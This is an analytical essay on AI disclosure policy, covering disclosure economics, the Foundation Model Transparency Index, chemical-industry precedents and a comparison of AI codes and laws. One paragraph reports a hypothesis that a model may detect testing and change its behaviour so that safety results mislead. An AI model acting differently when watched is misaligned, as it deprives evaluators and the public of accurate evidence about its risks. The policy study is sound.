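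If customers assume that a silent firm is average on a scale from 0 to 100, they value it at 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by disclosing. The firms that are still silent now range from 0 to 50, so customers value them at 25, and every firm above 25 discloses too. Customers then value silent firms at 12.5, and the process repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If AI firms behaved this way, governments would need little more than a ban on lying to get them to disclose.

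Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the value of the information to competitors. Suppose this cost is 20. A firm of quality *t* then gets *t* − 20 by disclosing. If all the firms below it stay silent, customers value a silent firm at *t*/2. The firm is indifferent when *t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40. All firms below 40 therefore stay silent, and customers value each of them at 20. A firm of quality 35 is better than customers think, but disclosing would leave it with only 15.

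A law can change this result by penalizing firms that stay silent. If the expected penalty is 10, the cut-off drops from 40 to 20, and if it is 20, every firm discloses. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a large fine has little effect if nobody checks.

### Where the model fails for AI risk

The model assumes that firms can prove their claims. A developer can publish a low score on a test of biological risk, but readers can't easily tell whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the AI system's abilities. If careful and careless reports look alike, the careful developer gets little credit for its work.

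Even the developer sometimes can't be sure that its test results are accurate. Rost distinguishes proprietary secrecy, which disclosure can fix, from cases in which a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, so that an honest company may publish a misleading result. He offers this as a hypothesis, since he alone rated the six governance arrangements he compared, and the most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions.

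Customers must also know that a silent firm has something to hide. Dye (1985) showed that firms can withhold bad results when a silent firm may simply have no information. In the same example, with free disclosure, if half of the firms never tested their products, tested firms below about 41 can stay silent and pass for untested ones. An AI developer can even skip a test whose result it would rather not know. This is a reason to require testing as well as disclosure.

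The assumption that customers care about the full value of quality is the most clearly false. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. A bank choosing a coding assistant gains little from knowing that the same model refuses to help with pathogens. If customers value each point of quality at only half its worth, a disclosure cost of 20 keeps every firm with quality below 80 silent. If they value it at less than two-fifths of its worth, no firm discloses. Better report formats can't fix this, because they don't change who bears the harm.

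### What companies publish when someone keeps score

The longest-running measure of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose AI model". The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a company's flagship model, the model itself and its use after release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which its public information is specific enough.

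*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and all three editions. Two researchers score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Companies can then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the 2025 average by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
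|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

The index seems to have no 2026 edition yet. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as in its third edition.

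The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in openness. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22. On the published scores, the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions averaged 49 in 2025, five or six points lower than the year before. Scores fell for seven of the nine, including Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18), and rose for IBM and Writer.

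Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Lower participation affects scores because companies often publish information for the first time in these reports. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, another said such transparency didn't suit a firm selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

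Individual answers are better evidence that companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much data and energy it used for training. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips for an earlier model but only the type for its newer one.

Companies were most secretive about training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for the size and composition of their data, 25% for usage data and 26% for computing power, compared with 69% for their usage policies. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, although journalists had widely reported such deals at other companies. Google declined to publish its computing figures because competitors or attackers might combine them with other details to work out its methods, which is the kind of disclosure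 cost in Verrecchia's model.

Other results also fit the theory. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Publishing a model's capabilities helps sell it, while published risks could be used in a lawsuit. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks.

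The most open companies may also have less to lose from disclosure. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, which is small by the leading developers' standards. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power were the most secretive.

The effect of codes is hard to detect in these scores. Signatories of the EU code, including xAI, averaged 11 points more than non-signatories, but Wan and colleagues think the code came too late to affect how much companies disclosed in 2025. Bommasani, who helped lead the index, also helped write the code. The researchers expect later editions of the index to show more openness about training data, because the AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of it whether or not they signed the code.

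By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time. The two groups overlap only partly, but companies seem to have disclosed more in response to the index's specific question and public score than under the general White House commitment.

The index counts only public information, so a detailed confidential report to the AI Office does not raise a company's score. It also weights each indicator equally, so a company gets the same credit for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing its risk tests.

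### Two experiments from the chemical industry

AI codes and laws are too new for long before-and-after studies. The American chemical industry offers an older comparison, because a voluntary programme and a disclosure law began there within a few years of each other. Both followed the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted the voluntary programme, Responsible Care, at the end of the 1980s. Members had to sign principles and follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and informing nearby communities. At first the association required no outside checks and had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

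King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong, perhaps because they needed a good reputation more.

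Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later addressed the concern that members and non-members were too different to compare. They found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. These results describe the programme before the association began requiring outside certification.

The mandatory scheme was the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report every year how much of it they released. The Environmental Protection Agency published the figures for each plant. A company could claim a trade secret only for a chemical's identity, and it still had to report the quantity, name the general class of chemical and justify its claim to the agency. Penalties could reach $25,000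 per violation per day, and private citizens could sue a plant that didn't report.

The law set no limit on emissions, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Hamilton (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

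Some of the reported reduction may not have happened. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could reflect plants dropping below the reporting threshold. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings didn't show the reported cuts in lead and nitric acid. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the reduction can't all be attributed to disclosure.

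The comparison with AI is useful but limited. Both sets of studies mainly measure pollution, whereas AI developers who sign these codes promise information. AI risk has no common unit like pounds of benzene, and investors can't rank companies that report their numbers differently. Chemical plants reported past releases, while AI developers estimate harms that may never happen. Details about AI risks could also help someone cause a disaster, which an emissions total would not.

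King and Lenox could test the voluntary programme only because the law had forced members and non-members to publish comparable figures. If the law required AI developers to report a few basic facts in a standard form, researchers could test AI codes in the same way.

### Four sets of rules compared

The AI rules differ most in who receives the information and what happens if a company withholds it.

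| | G7 reporting framework | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office, business customers and, where "necessary", the public | The public; a state office for incidents and risks from internal use | A committee of the company's own board |
| Deadline | None for joining; reports received by 1 September 2026 count in the next review | Normally when the model goes on sale; two to 15 days for serious incidents | When the developer releases the model; 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None for finishing an audit |
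| Exception | The company chooses how much detail to give | Public summaries can omit commercial secrets and details of safeguards | Trade secrets and security, with a description and reason for each omission | None written, because companies don't have to publish anything |
| Checker | None | The AI Office and, for most high-risk models, outside testers | The Attorney General can investigate; no routine audit | An auditor the company chooses |
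| Sanction | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | None, though false claims to customers could be illegal |

The EU code, which combines a voluntary text with statutory powers, gets the most detailed information of the four, but most of it goes to officials. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine codes, bills and proposals up to June 2026, concludes that the EU rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. California guarantees the public more information than the EU code does. The G7 framework is entirely public, but a company can fill in the form without revealing much. The accord adds a checker but gives outsiders no documents to read.

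### What codes do better

Codes are usually faster to produce than laws. The White House announced its 2023 commitments about two months after meeting the companies' chief executives. California took almost two years to get from Senator Wiener's first bill to a law in force, and the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. But negotiators often save time by leaving things out. The one-page accord still has no rules for auditors, while the EU code, the most detailed voluntary text, took a year to write.

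Codes can also cross borders more easily than laws. Companies from China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Seoul pledge, and an American state would struggle to regulate them. Signing hasn't always led to disclosure, though, and none of the Chinese signatories appears on METR's list of published frameworks. A law can also reach foreign companies if it controls access to a market. In the 2025 transparency index, none of the companies based outside Europe and the United States had signed the EU code, but the AI Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

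A stronger argument for voluntary codes is that they can ask for more detail than a law can. The EU code asks for random samples of a model's answers from each relevant test, and its drafters can change this request without going back to parliament. A company may also promise more when a mistake won't bring a penalty, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy. A legislature can get some of this benefit by passing a short law and letting an agency write and update the technical rules.

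### What laws do better

Laws apply even to companies that don't want to disclose anything, and the public may most need information from those companies. Meta refused to sign the EU code but still has to publish a summary of its training data. Only seven of the 23 companies contacted for the 2025 transparency index agreed to write a report, and companies can likewise decline to sign a code.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure either. The AI Office has asked more than 30 companies for missing training summaries. But under the law, the office can fine a company that ignores its requests.

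Laws also last longer than voluntary pledges. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's evaluators accused the four developers that had weakened their pledges of "moving the goalposts". Legislators can also change a law's requirements, as New York's did when they amended the RAISE Act, but they have to do so in public and by vote.

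Among the advantages of binding rules, penalties vary the most. A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover could matter to any developer, whereas SB 53's $1 million penalty is less than many of them spend on a single training run. In the unravelling model, a small penalty moves the disclosure cut-off only slightly. Publicity may have more effect, since the chemical companies reacted to falling share prices without being fined.

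Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. Rost gives his highest rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI. Under these rules, manufacturers supply evidence before sale and report problems afterwards, expert committees discuss the evidence, and the agency can recall a product. None of the four sets of AI rules in the table combines all of these steps, though the EU's rules come closest.

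### Do codes prepare the way for laws or delay them?

There is good evidence that voluntary codes make it easier to pass binding rules later. Companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023, promised them at the Seoul summit in 2024 and now have to publish them under state laws. CSIS finds the same four duties in every text it compared, including pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Legislators could see that companies were able to do these things, so it was harder to argue that the duties were impossible.

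The same history shows how codes can limit later laws. According to CSIS, modest bills that mirrored industry practice passed, while the strictest ones failed. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but fierce opposition led legislators to remove that requirement, as California's legislators did from SB 53. Illinois kept a similar requirement, so legislation can still go beyond industry practice. CSIS also cautions that companies may prefer light rules because they want flexibility rather than less safety.

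The evidence that codes delay laws is more indirect. Reporters found in 2023 that the White House signatories hoped to prevent or shape legislation, and the Trump administration has presented its accord as an alternative to regulation. The United States has had voluntary commitments for more than three years and still has no federal disclosure law for frontier models.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain how companies can achieve such a delay. In their model, citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed. An industry can therefore improve just enough that a campaign no longer seems worth the effort, even if citizens would have preferred the law. They also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, which suggests that companies were responding to the threat of regulation.

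None of this proves that Congress would have acted without the codes. The parties disagree about regulation, and the current administration opposed it before it had an accord to cite. The evidence for preparation is stronger because it comes directly from the texts, but it mostly concerns practices that companies had already accepted.

Governments can reduce the risk of delay by setting the date a law takes effect before they negotiate the code. The EU did this, so companies knew during negotiations that their legal duties would begin in August 2025 whatever the code contained. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last until regulation came into force, but they set no date for it.
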